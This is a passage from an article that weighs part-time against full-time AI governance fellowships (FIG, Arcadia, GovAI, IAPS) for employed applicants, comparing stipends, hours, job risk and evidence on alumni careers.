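| Pay | Depends on the project; often none mentioned | £12,000 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | None |
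| Choice of topic | Mostly set by project leads | Research track: the fellow's choice. Applied track: set by GovAI or a partner | Agreed with the supervisor, usually within the supervisor's existing work | Choice of set projects |
| Supervision | Depends on the lead | Research track: weekly meetings. Applied track: frequency unknown | Weekly meetings with a mentor and an IAPS manager | Team leader and outside expert; frequency unknown |
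| Peer contact | Online coworking and events; frequency unknown | Shared office, seminars, feedback meetings | Two weeks together, then weekly feedback sessions; shared offices for some | Team of four |
| Published outcomes | One paper that credits FIG; employers that made offers, without numbers | Fellows' projects; share of alumni working in the field | Projects and next steps of all 12 fellows in 2024; selected alumni since | A paper from Summer 2026; later jobs unknown |

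Some people can do the full-time programmes part-time. IAPS has a limited number of part-time places for "exceptional candidates" with day jobs and reduces the stipend in proportion. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which pays $21,000 for full-time work, may make a similar arrangement for think tank researchers, government staffers and other professionals already in Washington. In London, GovAI sometimes makes adjustments for senior candidates, but it does not say whether these include shorter hours.

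GovAI also runs a free course for people who work in US policy, with three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions a week. The schedule would fit around most jobs, but the course consists of reading and discussion, so participants are unlikely to produce a research paper.

### The hours

A FIG fellowship takes 60 to 120 hours, and Arcadia's minimum of eight hours a week comes to 96. A full-time fellow works 480 hours over 12 weeks, assuming a 40-hour week (GovAI and IAPS specify only "full-time"). A GovAI research fellow spends two weeks exploring the field before choosing a topic. Those 80 hours are more than an entire FIG fellowship at six hours a week.

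Fellows don't spend all of the 480 hours on their project. At IAPS, the two weeks in Washington take up 80 of them, and seminars and coaching take up some of the remaining 400. More than half of the last IAPS cohort also extended their fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks. An employee who has arranged three months of leave may have to turn down an extension or ask their employer for more time.

For a part-time fellow, the problem is the workload. Someone with a 40-hour job who adds eight to ten hours of research will work 48 to 50 hours a week for three months. Figures on how many people give up under that load are missing. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that sixteen people completed that year's part-time policy course, but not how many started it.

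### The money

Suppose an employee in London earns £60,000 a year before tax, and the exchange rate is $1.355 to the pound, based on the pound and dollar figures in GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026. Twelve weeks of salary is £60,000 × 12/52, or £13,846.

| Option | Salary given up | Stipend | Difference | Risk to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIG project without pay | £0 | £0 | £0 | Low if the employer agrees |
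| Arcadia Impact | £0 | £0 | £0 | Low if the employer agrees |
| GovAI, London | £13,846 | £12,000 | −£1,846 | Needs leave or resignation |
| IAPS Fellow, remote | £13,846 | £13,284 | −£562 | Needs leave or resignation |
| IAPS Fellow, London | £13,846 | £15,498 | +£1,652 | Needs leave or resignation |
| IAPS Senior Fellow, London | £13,846 | £19,926 | +£6,080 | Needs leave or resignation |

These figures leave out tax, pension contributions and rent, and rent could be a large cost for someone moving to London for GovAI. Leaving these aside, the GovAI stipend equals 12 weeks' pay on a salary of £52,000, so anyone who earns less would receive more during the fellowship than from their job.

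Most of the potential cost comes from losing the job. If the employer grants unpaid leave, the GovAI fellowship costs this person £1,846. If they have to resign and then need three months to find work, they lose another £15,000, for a total of £16,846. With the same three-month gap, even an IAPS Senior Fellow in London would end up nearly £9,000 behind. An applicant should therefore ask about unpaid leave before worrying about the stipend. They should also check whether the employer allows a second job during the leave, because the fellowship may count as one: GovAI calls its London payment a salary, and IAPS talks about hiring its fellows.

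The timing of offers can make it harder to leave a job for a full-time fellowship. IAPS expected to finish choosing its spring fellows by early December, about 11 weeks before the start, so someone with a three-month notice period could not resign in time. IAPS can sometimes delay a fellow's start by a few weeks, but the fellow would then miss some or all of the Washington events. GovAI planned to tell its winter applicants its decisions in October, which leaves somewhat longer before the 18 January start.

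The table leaves out the value of the time a part-time fellowship takes. At £60,000 for a 40-hour week, this person's time is worth about £29 an hour, so Arcadia's 96 unpaid hours are worth about £2,770, which is more than the GovAI fellowship would cost them with unpaid leave. However, few salaried employees could sell their evenings at that rate, while a parent of small children might value them at much more.

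A part-time place at IAPS could be the best deal. If the employee halved their usual hours and spent the other 20 hours a week on the fellowship, they would give up £6,923 in salary, receive about £6,642 from IAPS, and have 240 hours for the work. But they would need to get one of the few part-time places and have an employer willing to halve their hours.

Most applicants will never have to choose between a full-time fellowship and their job, because so few get in. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows, or about one for every 220 applications. (The director's note in the same annual report puts the number of fellows at 74.) IAPS expects to take up to 45 people in spring 2027 but doesn't say how many apply. Applying to GovAI doesn't put anyone's job at risk, and GovAI pays candidates for the longer work test.

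### The case for part-time entry

The figures above suggest that a part-time fellowship mainly protects someone's job rather than their income, since a full-time fellowship's stipend can cover most of the lost pay. The usual arguments for going part-time are that people can keep their income, don't have to move, and can find out whether they like the work without a large commitment.

Not having to move is a strong reason to choose FIG over GovAI, whose fellows work in its London or Washington office. It is a weaker reason to choose FIG over IAPS, which can hire remote fellows in many countries. The two weeks in Washington could still rule out IAPS for someone who cares for a relative or can't get a visa. IAPS provides an invitation letter, but fellows have to obtain the visa themselves.

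A part-time fellow who dislikes the work also keeps their job and loses only some evenings and weekends. How much they learn about what they like depends on the programme. Arcadia wants people who are already committed to a career in reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and it tells those interested in corporate compliance or AI ethics to look elsewhere, so it is poorly suited to someone still finding out whether the field appeals to them. FIG has been more welcoming to people who are unsure. But a FIG project usually tests whether someone likes research, and a person who might be happier running events or managing projects would learn more on an applied track at GovAI or IAPS.

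Another worry is that 96 hours is too little time for serious research. A paper from Arcadia Impact's Summer 2026 round is a useful test. Arcadia had advertised a project on laws in "middle powers" with Caio Machado of The Future Society, a policy organisation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) presented the results that August. It examines places, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models but can influence how people use those models.

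Schwab and colleagues read the legal texts provision by provision, because you can't tell who has to do what from a count of laws. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that no rule existed. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, so a government could appear to cover nearly everything while requiring very little of AI developers. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their own models.

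The paper is substantial and came out on time. If its four Arcadia authors each worked the advertised eight hours a week, they put in 384 hours in total, or 80% of the hours one full-time fellow would have. They may well have worked longer. They also had help from Machado, the fifth author, and from a dozen named people who checked the findings for particular jurisdictions. The paper is still a draft, and the team is still revising the data.

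The paper also lists each author's contributions, so an employer can see who did what. Schwab drafted text throughout, and the other three Arcadia authors each drafted between two and four subsections. A FIG fellow working alone would have to choose a much smaller question, but could take full credit for the work.

### The case for full-time entry

Extra hours should allow deeper projects, and some of the published work supports this. Tao Burga, an IAPS fellow in 2024, co-wrote a paper with another think tank on whether governance features built into AI chips would benefit American chip companies, and wrote a literature review comparing AI with nuclear technology. Christopher Covino drafted recommendations on three US government initiatives and published an article on how the AI industry might regulate itself. Either person's work would be hard to fit into 96 hours.

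A full-time fellowship doesn't guarantee a long publication. One alum featured by IAPS wrote a commentary piece, and another contributed to a report that had not yet been published. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) has an entry for each of 36 fellows, so outsiders can see who took part and what they worked on. FIG has published no comparable list.

Daily contact with researchers is probably a bigger advantage. IAPS reports that fellows in Washington count the relationships they form in the office among the most valuable parts of the programme. Three of the twelve fellows in the 2024 cohort did projects for or with The Future Society, which later hired all three. It had seen their work for three months and must have learned more from that than it would have from an interview. A part-time fellow can impress an employer in the same way, and one FIG project came with the possibility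 of a full-time role, but the employer would see far less of them.

In a 2025 survey by MATS, the research mentoring programme, 32 alumni credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The 123 respondents volunteered, and successful alumni may have been keener to answer. A good part-time mentor can write a reference too, so the survey doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from taking part full-time.

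The main evidence for the claim that full-time fellowships impress employers more is what their alumni did next. According to GovAI, about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. GovAI does not say how many alumni the figure covers or what counts as "longer-term". The figure is still far more useful than FIG's list of employers that made offers, because it includes alumni who did not get such a role.

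At least five of the 2024 IAPS fellows moved into new staff jobs: the three at The Future Society, one at GovAI and one at Microsoft. Covino stayed at the US government's cybersecurity agency and added a part-time advisory role at IAPS, while another fellow stayed at the UN's disarmament office. A full-time fellowship can evidently be useful to people who keep their old job, though IAPS doesn't say whether these two took leave.

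Many of these people already had impressive careers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows. Ten are Senior Fellows, among them a former senior US Army official and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. Calvin Duff had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and had just finished a GovAI fellowship. Kristina Kempkey had done research at FIG and MATS and had more than 20 years of experience in national security and foreign policy. Her case shows that a FIG project can come before a full-time fellowship, but it is unclear how much the project helped her application.

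Comparing GovAI's 60% with any figure from FIG can't show that full-time work is better, because GovAI rejects more than 99% of its applicants, and GovAI, IAPS, Arcadia and FIG have not published any comparison with people who nearly got in.

In *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, made such a comparison in another field, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowship programmes. It compared how the careers of fellows and finalists changed over time, so that a steady difference between the two groups from before the fellowship would not distort the result. In the year after the programme ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship.

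So a fellowship can change where people work, even when fellows are compared with applicants who nearly got a place. The result may not carry over to AI governance, since these programmes exist to bring people into government. It also doesn't show whether 480 hours would do more for a career than 96. GovAI has now built a database of its alumni's careers, and could run the same comparison on its own fellowships if it added the finalists it turned down.
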